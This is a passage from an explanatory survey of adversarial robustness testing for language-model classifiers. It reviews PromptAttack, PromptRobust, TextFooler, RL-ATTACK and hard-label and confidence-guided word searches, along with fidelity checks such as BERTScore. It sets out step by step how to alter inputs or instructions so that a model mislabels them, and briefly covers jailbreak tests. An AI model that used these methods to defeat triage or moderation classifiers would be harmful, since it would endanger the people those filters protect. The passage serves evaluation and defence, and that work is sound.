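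In the few-shot variant, the attack guidance also includes five examples of the requested edit, each written as an original sentence, an arrow and an altered sentence. Xu and colleagues expected the examples to help the model follow the instruction and write better candidates.

### Counting the calls

The ensemble takes 19 calls for each input that the model first classifies correctly: one to classify the original, nine to write the candidates and nine to classify them. Testers can skip the classification calls for rejected candidates by running the fidelity filter first. The five examples make the attack prompts longer but add no calls.

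Testing several task descriptions takes more model calls. The attack prompt doesn't include the task description, so the tester can reuse the same nine candidates but has to repeat the classification for each description. Xu and colleagues list 12 task descriptions for SST-2. Using all of them on one review would take 129 calls, 120 of them for classification.

PromptAttack takes an estimated two seconds per input against GPT-3.5, compared with 50 seconds for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++. These figures measure the time needed to generate adversarial examples, a step testers can skip by downloading a fixed list. PromptAttack is therefore faster than building a new list but slower than running an existing one.

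PromptAttack is adaptive only in a limited sense. The tester uses the target's answers to choose which candidate to keep, but does not use failed attempts to write better ones.

### Results by instruction

Xu and colleagues tested Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, two open models from Meta, and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The five GLUE tasks make six test sets, because MNLI has two. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, of each instruction against GPT-3.5 after filtering.

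| Instruction | SST-2, no examples | SST-2, five examples | All six sets, no examples | All six sets, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put typos in up to two words | 4.31 | 3.13 | 10.09 | 10.05 |
| Change up to two letters | 17.76 | 18.87 | 14.60 | 16.58 |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 3.87 | 5.51 | 8.85 | 10.37 |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.38 | 6.44 | 3.23 | 6.76 |
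| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.88 | 6.20 | 5.31 | 8.41 |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.69 | 33.66 | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Add a meaningless user handle | 22.36 | 25.75 | 13.70 | 15.23 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.41 | 39.18 | 9.57 | 14.96 |
| Change the syntax | 17.55 | 48.87 | 11.75 | 16.99 |

The instruction that produced the smiley worked on 3.87% of the SST-2 reviews that GPT-3.5 had classified correctly, so the example isn't typical, although the paper's abstract says that a simple emoji can "easily mislead" GPT-3.5.

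Xu and colleagues' conclusion that sentence-level changes are the most powerful depends almost entirely on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Over the other five test sets, the three sentence-level instructions average 11.3% with examples in the prompt, and the three character-level instructions average 13.0%. Changing the syntax averages 10.6% on those five sets with or without examples, so its large gain from examples comes only from SST-2. One reason may be that a model can easily make a review kinder while rewriting it, in which case the new label might be right. On the other five sets, which don't test sentiment, changing a letter or two was the most effective instruction, at 16.1% with examples.

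Each instruction alone succeeds on less than half of every test set, but the ensemble needs only one of the nine to succeed. On SST-2 with examples, it raises the ASR from 48.87% for the best instruction to 75.23%. If the nine instructions succeeded independently, the combined ASR would be about 90%. The lower result suggests that some reviews are vulnerable to several kinds of edit and others to none of the nine. For safety-critical use, it would be worth finding out what the vulnerable inputs have in common, which an average can't show.

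Making nine attempts also increases the likelihood that at least one succeeds by chance. Xu and colleagues ran the main experiments with GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's default settings, under which the same prompt can get different answers on different calls. If an unchanged review got the wrong answer 2% of the time, at least one of nine repeats would be wrong for about 17% of reviews. A tester can measure this by sending each original nine more times and counting how often the label changes. Without such a control, some of the ensemble's successes may have been due to chance rather than the edits.

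### The classification prompt changes the result

Xu and colleagues averaged their main results over four kinds of task description. A task-oriented description contains only the instruction to give the label, while a role-oriented one first assigns the model a role, such as sentiment classifier. They used each type with and without three solved examples, which show the model how to classify and are separate from the five that show it how to write an attack.

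The PromptAttack paper reports that role-oriented descriptions always lower the ASR and suggests them as a possible defence, but its figures include exceptions. With the ensemble alone, a role-oriented description without solved examples lowered GPT-3.5's ASR on RTE from 38.87% to 30.84%, but raised it slightly on SST-2. It also raised Llama2-7B's ASR on SST-2 from 62.00% to 73.16%.

The solved examples made a far larger difference to Llama2-7B. On QNLI, the ensemble's ASR was 5.23% with a plain task-oriented description and 87.77% when the description included three solved examples. The published average for this model and task, 45.62%, is far from both. Xu and colleagues guess that the additional text confuses small models. Llama2-7B may also have given nearly every pair the same label when it had no examples, in which case its low ASR would mean little. The paper's tables omit the accuracy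 figures that could decide between these explanations.

The ICLR version also tests other ways to prompt GPT-3.5 on SST-2. With the few-shot ensemble, the ASR was 76.98% for a plain task description. It rose to 85.74% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and to 82.56% when a program searched for the best wording of the description. Only solved examples lowered it, to 71.62%. Part of the rise might come from better accuracy, since ASR counts only inputs the model classifies correctly before the attack, and a better prompt can add harder reviews to that group. Even so, these results do not support the idea that asking the model to reason protects it.

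Xu and colleagues also tried a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It lowered the few-shot ensemble's average ASR by only 0.6 percentage points. Filtering out garbled text will miss most of these attacks, because a language model wrote them and they read fairly normally.

### Why examples helped GPT-3.5 and hurt Llama2

Adding five example edits to the attack prompt had opposite effects on different models. The table gives the ensemble's average ASR, as a percentage.

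| Target | Filtered, no examples | Filtered, five examples | Unfiltered, no examples | Unfiltered, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 50.82 | 40.08 | 71.73 | 72.63 |
| Llama2-13B | 63.20 | 61.80 | 82.31 | 83.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.54 | 48.34 | 59.90 | 59.15 |

Llama2-7B tended to copy the format of the examples, returning the original sentence, an arrow and then the altered version instead of just the new sentence. For the review about the humour, it returned the original, an arrow, a sentence saying that the humour "resonates deeply", and a random user handle. The filter rejected many such replies. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model's poorer understanding of the prompt.

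The unfiltered results support that account. Without the filter, the examples changed the average by less than one percentage point for all three models, so they had little effect on how often a candidate fooled the target. Instead, they changed how many successful candidates passed the filter, raising the number for GPT-3.5 and lowering it for Llama2.

The size of the benefit for GPT-3.5 is less certain. More than half of it comes from SST-2, and at least one of the published numbers for the matched version of MNLI must be wrong. The main results give an ASR of 45.97% with examples, only two points higher than without them. But the four figures for the separate kinds of task description average 56.4%, which would make the gain 12 points.

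Llama2-7B's filtered ASR fell by more than ten points because the model formatted its replies badly. Someone who saw only the filtered scores could mistake the drop for an improvement in robustness, although the model had not become better at classifying text.

### Trying one model's candidates on another

If self-attack worked because a model can target its own weaknesses, its own candidates should fool it more often than another model's. Xu and colleagues' transfer experiment roughly tests this. Candidates that GPT-3.5 wrote, with examples in the prompt, had an average ASR of 64.91% on Llama2-7B and 73.84% on Llama2-13B. Both figures are higher than either Llama2 model achieved against itself, because GPT-3.5 wrote more effective candidates. In the other direction, Llama2-7B's candidates reached 38.15% on GPT-3.5, compared with 42.54% for candidates that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples.

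For these figures, Xu and colleagues gave the new target all nine candidates for each input, including those that had failed on the first model, and counted a success if any of them worked. This is a new search with nine attempts rather than a test of transfer in the usual sense, so the rates are not directly comparable with results from a fixed list. The published rates for Llama2-7B's candidates on Llama2-13B are also probably a copying error, because they match Llama2-13B's self-attack results to the second decimal place in every test set.

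GPT-3.5's candidates also allow a fairer comparison between models than self-attack does, because every target receives the same text. By this measure, GPT-3.5 is still more robust than Llama2, and Llama2-13B is still less robust than the smaller Llama2-7B. A tester comparing several models could likewise have one capable model write the candidates for all of them.

Xu and colleagues also tried the candidates on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on each task. GPT-3.5's candidates fooled BERT only 37% of the time on average, and RoBERTa only 34%. Adversarial training lowered the rates by two percentage points for BERT and less than one for RoBERTa. A small classifier trained for one task can evidently be harder to fool than a much larger general-purpose model, which matters to an organisation that only needs to sort messages.

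They released the adversarial examples made against GPT-3.5 as a dataset called AdvGLUE-GPT, which for any other model is one more fixed list.

### Labels and refusals

PromptAttack requires the tester to know the correct label of every input, since the attack prompt states it. GLUE inputs already have labels, but the clinic from the earlier example would first need nurses to label a set of real messages. Each message's label then also applies to its nine candidates, but only if the edits preserve the meaning.

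The method also assumes that the model will agree to write the attack. Few models would refuse to add a smiley to a film review. But a prompt for the clinic's sorter might state that a message about chest pain is urgent and ask for a version that should be labelled routine, and a model trained to avoid harm could reasonably refuse. The filter would probably reject the refusal as too different from the original message, and the software would record a failed attack. A model that refuses every such request would have an ASR near zero, even though an attacker could still write the text by hand or with another model. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from candidates that failed to fool the classifier.

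### Near-zero results on newer models

Two later studies ran parts of PromptAttack on models from 2024. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) used only the synonym instruction, with about 21 queries per input. On SST-2, the instruction's ASR was 2.22% against Meta's Llama-3-8B and 3.57% against Mistral-7B, a small open model. These low rates are not clear evidence of progress, because the synonym instruction was also the weakest one against GPT-3.5 in 2023, at 1.38% on the same task.

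Formento and colleagues then attacked the same models with their own method, which also replaces words with synonyms but keeps a replacement only if it lowers the model's stated confidence. This attack succeeded on 19.73% of inputs for Llama-3-8B and 17.94% for Mistral-7B, so both models were five to nine times more vulnerable to changed words than self-attack had indicated. The models were poor at choosing effective synonyms when they were only told to do so.

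Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, ran the full few-shot ensemble on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on Llama-3-70B. They used five sets of 100 to 300 items, covering spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false political statements, instead of GLUE. They also turned off the fidelity filters to maximize PromptAttack's chance of success. Its ASR was between 0% and 1.15% on every set, which, given their reported accuracy figures, amounts to about three successes in roughly 1,300 attacks.

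Sultana and colleagues attribute this to modern models being harder to mislead with small changes. That may be part of the explanation, but the result is suspiciously low, because the same ensemble had fooled GPT-3.5 on 59% of GLUE inputs without the filter. Sultana and colleagues also observe that language models often remove the hatred when they paraphrase hateful text. With no filter, such a paraphrase should count as a success, because the classifier would label it harmless. Refusals to write the attack would explain the missing successes, as would replies that repeated the original unchanged. A count of refusals or a sample of the raw replies could show which of these happened.

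All the items in this study belonged to the harmful class, such as spam or hate speech. Missing harmful content is a moderation filter's most serious error, but with only harmful items in the test, a classifier that tends to label everything spam would look very robust. The study also introduces two rival methods, so its researchers had less reason than an independent group to investigate why PromptAttack did so badly.

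### Adding feedback

Two rival methods, Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor, keep PromptAttack's central idea of having a language model write the attack, but replace its fixed instructions with several rounds of feedback. In Dynamic Deceptor, a single model uses different prompts to explain why the target gave its answer, turn that explanation into an instruction for the input, write the new text, and score its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the attempt fails, the explanation and similarity score are included in the next one, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor leaves out the first two steps, and the model chooses what to change as it writes the text. With GPT-4o, the dynamic version cost an average of 7 cents per input and the static version 1.5 cents.

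Against GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor's ASR was between 47% and 97% on the same five sets where PromptAttack's was near zero. Some of these successes are doubtful, because a moderator might well also judge the altered text harmless. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their altered comments were often less aggressive than the originals, and that their altered spam often lost its links and phone numbers. Still, the gap is too large to treat PromptAttack's near-zero scores as evidence that these models are safe from rewritten text.

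A target that judges similarity too leniently can look more vulnerable than it is. When Llama-3-70B was the judge, it gave high scores to altered spam that kept only fragments of the original message, which inflated the ASR. When Sultana and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as both writer and judge, Dynamic Deceptor's ASR against Llama-3-70B fell on all five sets, from 86% to 53% on toxic comments and from 100% to 61% on false political statements. A target can also look more robust than it is if it writes weak adversarial inputs.

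## Altering the instructions, and searching one query at a time

AdvGLUE and PromptAttack alter only the sample. A tester can instead alter the task description, or edit one sample repeatedly and use the target's reply to each edit to choose the next. Both methods work through an ordinary interface, but the repeated search is much easier when the interface returns probabilities along with the text.

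### PromptRobust: altering the task description

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first released as PromptBench, measures how much a model's performance falls when its task description changes and the samples stay the same. It adapts seven attacks at four levels. Five also appear in AdvGLUE: TextBugger at the character level, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK at the word level, and CheckList and StressTest at the sentence level. DeepWordBug, a second character-level attack, also adds typos. The semantic-level attack imitates the phrasing of people from different countries by having GPT-4 write the instruction in one of six other languages and Google Translate turn it back into English.

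The benchmark covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, from GLUE's sentence tasks to translation and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues considered nine models but dropped three that did badly even with unaltered instructions. The remaining six were Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2 (two open models from Google), Vicuna-13B, Llama2-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

For each combination of model and dataset, they wrote task-oriented and role-oriented instructions, with and without three solved examples. They kept the best three of each of these four kinds and attacked all 12 in seven ways, producing 84 altered instructions. Across 57 combinations, this gave 4,788.

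The search is expensive because it has to try each candidate instruction on a whole set of samples. Altering one instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, or about 20,000 calls with the 200 samples that Zhu and colleagues used for ChatGPT. At the price per prompt that *DecodingTrust* reported for GPT-4 in 2023, one altered instruction would have cost about $72, and the 84 needed for one dataset about $6,000. Zhu and colleagues considered the search too costly to run on GPT-4, so they tested that model only on the instructions they had made against ChatGPT.

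### The performance drop rate

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Zhu and colleagues use the performance drop rate (PDR), which is the share of its original score that a model loses. With $T$ for the task description and $A(T)$ for the altered one,

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum M[f(x, A(T)), y]}{\sum M[f(x, T), y]}$$

Here $M$ is the score for one answer. In classification it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the PDR is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the PDR is 0.25.

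The attack success rate (ASR) counts only right answers that become wrong. The PDR measures the net change, so answers that go from wrong to right offset losses. A negative PDR means the model did better with the altered instruction. The PDR also does not show the starting score, since a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 20% to 10% both give 0.5.

The table shows how each attack changed one of the benchmark's instructions, "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem", and the attack's average PDR over all models and datasets.

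| Attack | Change to the instruction | Average PDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 0.21 |
| DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 0.17 |
| TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 0.31 |
| BERT-ATTACK | "sum" for "answer" | 0.33 |
| CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 0.12 |
| StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 0.11 |
| Semantic | "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |

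Word-level attacks reduced performance the most, by about a third on average. (The paper's introduction gives 39%, which does not match its results.) Some of these edits change what the instruction asks for, as "calculate the address" clearly does. Five evaluators judged a sample of 100 altered instructions and accepted at least 85% of them. Excluding the unacceptable ones reduced the average performance drop for the two word-level attacks only slightly, to 0.29 and 0.31, so distorted instructions explain little of the drop.

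The results for individual models are harder to interpret. Vicuna had the highest average PDR, at 0.69, but its average accuracy on SST-2 with unaltered instructions was only 21%, when random guessing between the two labels would get about 50%. Vicuna must often have replied with something other than a permitted label even without an attack, so its PDR partly reflects a general difficulty in following instructions.

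GPT-4 had one of the lowest average PDRs, at 0.08, but it was tested only on instructions altered to attack ChatGPT, and these transferred poorly to other models. The instructions that BERT-ATTACK made against ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 5%, while those it made against Flan-T5-large itself lowered it by 21%. GPT-4's low PDR is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Why the instruction matters to an operator

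The clinic in the earlier example would use one instruction for every message its sorter handles, so a poor instruction can spoil thousands of answers, while a typo in a message can spoil only one. Suppose the sorter handles 2,000 messages a day at 95% accuracy and so makes 100 errors. If somebody rewords the instruction and the PDR is 0.08, accuracy falls to 87.4% and errors rise to 252 a day.

Patients can't edit the instruction, so a change is more likely to come from a colleague who tidies up the wording or translates it for another site. Zhu and colleagues also say they aim to imitate ordinary mistakes rather than attack models. But they search for the most damaging version, so their averages probably overstate the effect of a casual rewording.

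The clinic can measure that effect by writing 30 reasonable versions of the instruction and running each on the same 500 labelled messages, which takes 15,000 calls. It could then settle on the best wording and repeat the test whenever somebody wants to change it.

Solved examples seem to help. Instructions with three of them had an average PDR of 0.21, compared with 0.33 or 0.34 for instructions without any. Assigning the model a role made almost no difference, which is another reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' suggestion that role-oriented descriptions could serve as a defence.

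### Altered instructions with AdvGLUE samples

Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 altered instructions together with altered samples from AdvGLUE. The accuracy figures below are averages over the five AdvGLUE tasks. The PDR compares each altered instruction with the unaltered one on the same AdvGLUE samples.

| Instruction | Samples | Accuracy (%) | PDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 81.48 | |
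| Unaltered | AdvGLUE | 66.91 | |
| DeepWordBug | AdvGLUE | 64.32 | 0.04 |
| TextBugger | AdvGLUE | 57.79 | 0.14 |
| CheckList | AdvGLUE | 64.61 | 0.03 |
| StressTest | AdvGLUE | 60.52 | 0.10 |
| Semantic | AdvGLUE | 38.95 | 0.42 |
| BERT-ATTACK | AdvGLUE | 24.64 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | AdvGLUE | 10.73 | 0.84 |

For BERT-ATTACK, for example, the PDR is $1 - 24.64/66.91$, or about 0.63. The altered samples alone lower GPT-4's score by about 15 percentage points, and the word-level instructions lower it by a further 42 to 56. The table has no row for altered instructions with ordinary samples, so it can't show whether the two kinds of alteration amplify each other's effects.

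The largest drops may be the least dangerous in practice, because an operator would probably notice a total failure quickly, while a drop of 10% or 15% in which every reply still looks normal could go unnoticed for months. With BERT-ATTACK's instruction, for example, GPT-4 got 0% on both SST-2 and QQP. Confusion between two labels would leave accuracy near 50%, so GPT-4 probably stopped giving permitted labels, or else it swapped them consistently.

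One alteration, adding CheckList's random characters to the instruction, raised GPT-4's accuracy on SST-2 from 63.51% to 69.59%, a PDR of about −0.10. The percentages are consistent with AdvGLUE's public set of 148 reviews, so GPT-4 classified nine more reviews correctly, and random variation could account for some of that gain.

### Searching for the words that matter

PromptRobust looks for one edit that harms many samples. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, in their original form, look for edits to a single sample, and they use the target's probabilities as a guide. Write $C(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the target gives to the correct label $y$. The search then works as follows:

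1. Send the original text and record $C(y \mid x)$.
2. Remove each word in turn, send the shortened text and see how far the probability falls. The influence of word $w_n$ is $I(w_n) = C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x \setminus w_n)$, where $x \setminus w_n$ is the text without that word.
3. Take the most influential word, try several replacements and keep the one that lowers the probability most.
4. Move to the next most influential word, and continue until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

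This is a greedy search, because it takes the best edit available at each step and doesn't revisit earlier edits. Ranking the words of a 19-word review takes 20 calls. Trying 40 replacements for each of the top three words takes up to 120 more.

An example from Formento and colleagues shows why small changes in probability are useful, although their method picks words at random instead of ranking them. A 19-word review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama-3-8B labels it positive, with an estimated probability of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raises that probability to 0.33. The label is still positive, but the search keeps the edit because the probability rose. Replacing "look" with "heed" then raises it to 0.78, and the label changes. The edited review is odd English, but few readers would call it negative.

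### RL-ATTACK: an attacker that learns its replacements

TextFooler draws its replacements from the same source whichever model it attacks. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small attacker to learn which replacements work on a particular target. The attacker is a version of BERT, and training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights.

During training, the attacker replaces tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) at random positions and sends the altered text to the target. It then receives a reward:

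$$r = \alpha\,[C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid \tilde{x})] + (1-\alpha)\,S(x, \tilde{x})$$

The expression in square brackets is the target's loss of confidence in the correct label, and $S$ is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Training makes high-reward replacements more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it needs no gradients from the target because the tester can compute the reward from the target's outputs.

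To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK ranks the tokens by influence as above, then tries up to 40 of the trained attacker's suggestions for each of the top three. Chen and colleagues tested it on both parts of MNLI and on SNLI, a similar dataset of premises and hypotheses. The table gives robust accuracy, which they call post-attack accuracy, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | RL-ATTACK | Same attacker, untrained | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
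| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) | 5.7% (16) |
| MNLI-m | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) | 7.9% (19) |
| MNLI-mm | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) | 7.0% (24) |

All the targets in this table were BERT classifiers trained for the task. BERT is a small, old type of model, so the near-total collapse under score-guided search can't be extrapolated to current general-purpose models.

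Most of the drop in accuracy also came from the search itself. An untrained attacker reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%, and training lowered it by only another one to four percentage points. The query counts exclude training queries. Chen and colleagues regard these as a minor concern because they trained against cheap models they ran themselves, but a tester who trained against a commercial model would have to pay for those queries.

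Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in the final inference runs, so the reward for keeping the meaning did not affect these results. Only the limit of three replaced tokens kept the altered text close to the original. In one of their examples, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" turned "people." into "peopleg" and changed BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral", which is clearly an error. But replacing one noun in a short hypothesis can make "neutral" the right answer. The average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.73, where identical texts score 1, so the apparent failure rate of 98% or more may include some correct answers to changed questions.

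Chen and colleagues also tried the method on general-purpose models, but these were jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than how often it errs on legitimate inputs. They trained the attacker against a safety classifier, sent the altered requests to each target and had automatic judges decide whether the responses were safe. For GPT-5.4-mini, 93% of responses were still safe according to one judge and 84% according to another. For the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 12% and 42%.

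### When the interface returns only text

The influence formula doesn't work if the interface returns only the label. Suppose a classifier gives "entailment" a probability of 92%, and removing one word lowers this to 85%. The interface returns "entailment" both times, so the word appears to have no influence. The same is true of every word whose removal alone doesn't change the label.

Soft-label attacks use the model's probabilities, while hard-label attacks use only its answer. Researchers disagree about which of these are black-box. Formento and colleagues apply the term only to hard-label attacks and call access to probabilities gray-box, whereas Chen and colleagues call RL-ATTACK black-box although it depends on probabilities. Anyone choosing a "black-box" method therefore has to check which model outputs it used. In early 2025, Formento and colleagues treated access to text alone as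 the realistic case for commercial models.

One hard-label approach, used by SSPAttack, is to replace many words at once until the label is wrong, then restore or improve words one at a time, checking after each change that the label is still wrong. Such methods can be very effective when allowed many queries. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, four hard-label methods reduced BERT's accuracy to between 1.3% and 2.9%, but they used 1,000 queries and changed 12% to 20% of the text, whereas RL-ATTACK changed 3% to 5%.

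If the model's settings allow its answers to vary, a tester can also estimate the missing probability by sending the same text many times and counting the answers. Distinguishing a probability of 92% from one of 85% with reasonable certainty takes about 160 calls for each version of the text, so ranking the words of a 19-word review would take more than 3,000 calls.

Formento and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, the model's stated confidence, to guide their synonym search. For SST-2, one prompt asks the model for 20 guesses at the label, and a second asks it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". They weight the guesses by these ratings and treat each label's share of the total weight as its probability.

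The table compares this method with two hard-label methods. AG News contains news articles to sort into four topics, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. Each cell gives the ASR, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Target | Dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 8.4% (171) | 9.7% (83) | 19.7% (26) |
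| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 19.4% (100) | 26.7% (153) | 30.7% (42) |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 24.7% (52) | 29.7% (20) | 45.7% (11) |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 16.1% (184) | 14.1% (73) | 17.9% (25) |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 26.4% (77) | 20.0% (159) | 38.3% (43) |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 26.2% (46) | 31.0% (21) | 39.3% (11) |

Stated confidence gave the highest ASR in all six comparisons and needed the fewest queries per success. However, if the published counts treat the two prompts as one query, a tester would need to make about twice as many calls as reported. The ASR advantage varied. On SST-2, stated confidence doubled the ASR against Llama-3-8B but added less than two percentage points against Mistral-7B.

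The high rates on StrategyQA are less alarming than they look because both models answered only about 60% of the unaltered questions correctly, when guessing would get about half. A model that is nearly guessing will change its answer easily. The results on SST-2, where the models got around 90% right before the alterations, are more informative about a model that is good enough to use.

Showing a confidence rating to users therefore carries a risk. A clinic might want its sorter to report one so that nurses can review the doubtful cases, but if the people who send the text can also see the rating, they can use it to find out which edits are working.

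Xiao and colleagues also rely on stated confidence. Their prompt asks the model to give a confidence score to three decimal places for every label. They replace the greedy search with a beam search, which keeps several altered versions at each step, up to six in most experiments. The search keeps more versions when recent edits have lowered the confidence and fewer when they haven't. It can also bring back the best earlier version if the latest edits are worse.

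These additions matter most on long texts. On AG News with Llama2-13B, a plain beam search succeeded on 48% of inputs and used 688 queries per success, while the full method succeeded on 75% and used 454. But the search can edit the instruction as well as the sample, and the published success rates don't separate the two kinds of edit, so some successes may come from a damaged instruction. Xiao and colleagues noticed that smaller models sometimes produced unstable or incorrect confidence scores, which misdirects the search.

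Finally, a tester can run the search on an open surrogate model, where probabilities are available. Xiao and colleagues' examples transferred well between two sizes of the same model. Examples made on Llama2-70B worked on Llama2-13B 82% to 88% of the time, and examples made on the smaller model worked on the larger one 52% to 76% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between unrelated models, so this option is most promising when the target is closely related to an open model.

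### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in what the interface must return and how many calls they use. The table includes the fixed list and PromptAttack for comparison.

| Method | Part altered | Interface must return | Correct labels needed | Calls to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE | Sample | Text | Supplied with the list | 1 per item |
| PromptAttack ensemble | Sample | Text | One per input | 19 per input |
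| PromptRobust | Task description | Text | One per sample, reusable for every instruction | About 20,000 per altered instruction with 200 samples |
| TextFooler | Sample | Probabilities | One per input | 60 to 86 per input on BERT |
| RL-ATTACK | Sample | Probabilities | One per input, plus a labelled training set | 13 to 16 per input on BERT, after training |
| Hard-label search | Sample | Text | One per input | 20 to 184 per success on small chat models; 1,000 per input on BERT |
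| Stated confidence, greedy search | Sample | Text that includes a confidence rating | One per input | 11 to 43 per success on small chat models |
| Stated confidence, beam search | Sample and task description | Text that includes a confidence score | One per input | 358 to 454 per success on Llama2-13B |

For the clinic's 500 labelled messages, the PromptAttack ensemble would take up to 9,500 calls, while a hard-label search with a budget of 1,000 queries per message could take 500,000. The clinic could sensibly test rewordings of the instruction first, since a fault there affects every message, and then run a search on the messages the model labels correctly. If the interface returns probabilities, the search should use them. Otherwise, asking the model for its confidence needs the fewest calls, and a hard-label search on a smaller sample can check whether unreliable confidence ratings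 made the search miss failures.

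## Checking that an altered input keeps its correct answer

All the methods described so far keep the original label after altering a text and count any other answer as an error. If the alteration changed the correct answer, the tester counts a correct response as an error. Suppose a patient writes "The chest pain has not gone away" and a tester's program deletes "not". The original message was urgent, but the altered one may well be routine. If it is, a model that correctly classifies it as routine raises the attack success rate (ASR), while a model that relies only on the words "chest pain" and still classifies it as urgent appears robust.

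### Counting changed words

The word modification ratio is the share of a text's words that the alteration changes:

$$h_{\text{word}}(x, \tilde{x}) = \frac{\text{number of words changed}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

PromptAttack's fidelity filter takes its 15% limit on this ratio from AdvGLUE. Deleting "not" from the seven-word chest-pain message gives a ratio of 14.3%, which is within the limit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "a winter's day" replaces one word in eight.

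The ratio can also be high when the meaning hasn't changed. "My chest still hurts" is as urgent as the original message, but almost every word is different. Xu and colleagues therefore check paraphrases and other sentence-level rewrites with BERTScore alone.

### Comparing words by their vectors

BERTScore compares two texts using RoBERTa, which turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The product of two normalised vectors is close to 1 when the words are used in similar ways. Let the original have $l$ words with vectors $v_i$, and the altered text $\tilde{l}$ words with vectors $\tilde{v}_j$. The calculation has three steps:

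1. For each original word, find the most similar word in the altered text, then average these similarities: $p = \frac{1}{l}\sum_i \max_j v_i^\top \tilde{v}_j$.
2. Do the same starting from the altered text: $q = \frac{1}{\tilde{l}}\sum_j \max_i v_i^\top \tilde{v}_j$.
3. Combine the two averages: $h_{\text{bert}}(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$.

The score is an average over words, so one decisive word has little effect on it. Suppose a tester deletes "not" from a 20-word message. If the other 19 words match perfectly and the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.6, then $p$ is 0.98, $q$ is 1 and the score is 0.99. The real score would be a little lower, since removing a word also shifts its neighbours' vectors, but it could easily stay above PromptAttack's threshold of about 0.93.

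In practice, BERTScores also span less than the full range from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues list an AdvGLUE++ item in which "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" has become "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green", and the altered sentence still has a BERTScore of 0.80.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold for each task to the average BERTScore of AdvGLUE's items, which ranges from 0.924 on QQP to 0.938 on RTE. Some AdvGLUE items must fall below that average, so the filter would reject them even if human annotators had approved them. It would be better to set the threshold at the score below which people stop giving the original label.

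The tester uses an altered text only if it passes every check that applies to its kind of edit. Otherwise, the tester uses the original text and counts the attack as failed.

### PromptAttack's published successes

The table below shows altered SST-2 reviews from Xu and colleagues' paper. All were originally negative, and GPT-3.5 classified the altered versions as positive. The last column is a reader's judgement, not a result from the paper.

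| Instruction | Edit | Is "negative" still right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put in typos | "dizzy" → "dizzzy" | Yes |
| Change letters | "really bad movies" → "really sad movies" | Probably, since the review still says the film is "not silly fun" |
| Add characters | ":)" after the offer of Enron stock | Debatable |
| Add neutral words | "finally plugged" → "finally effectively plugged" | Debatable |
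| Paraphrase | "robbery may be the only way to pay" → "it may provide the necessary means to finance" | Doubtful |
| Change the syntax | "is a triple-espresso endurance challenge" → "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge" | No |

The last reviewer complained that the film *Chelsea Walls* has virtually nothing interesting for an audience to focus on. In the rewrite, the film is exhilarating despite that lack. Most readers would probably call the rewrite positive, in which case GPT-3.5 was right to call it positive too. The instruction was only to use a new syntactic structure, so GPT-3.5 added the praise on its own.

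The paraphrased review jokes that a director should keep his ski mask because he may need to rob someone to pay for his next film. Without the word "robbery", the criticism is much less clear and the review reads almost like financial advice, though a reader who associates ski masks with robbers may still get the joke.

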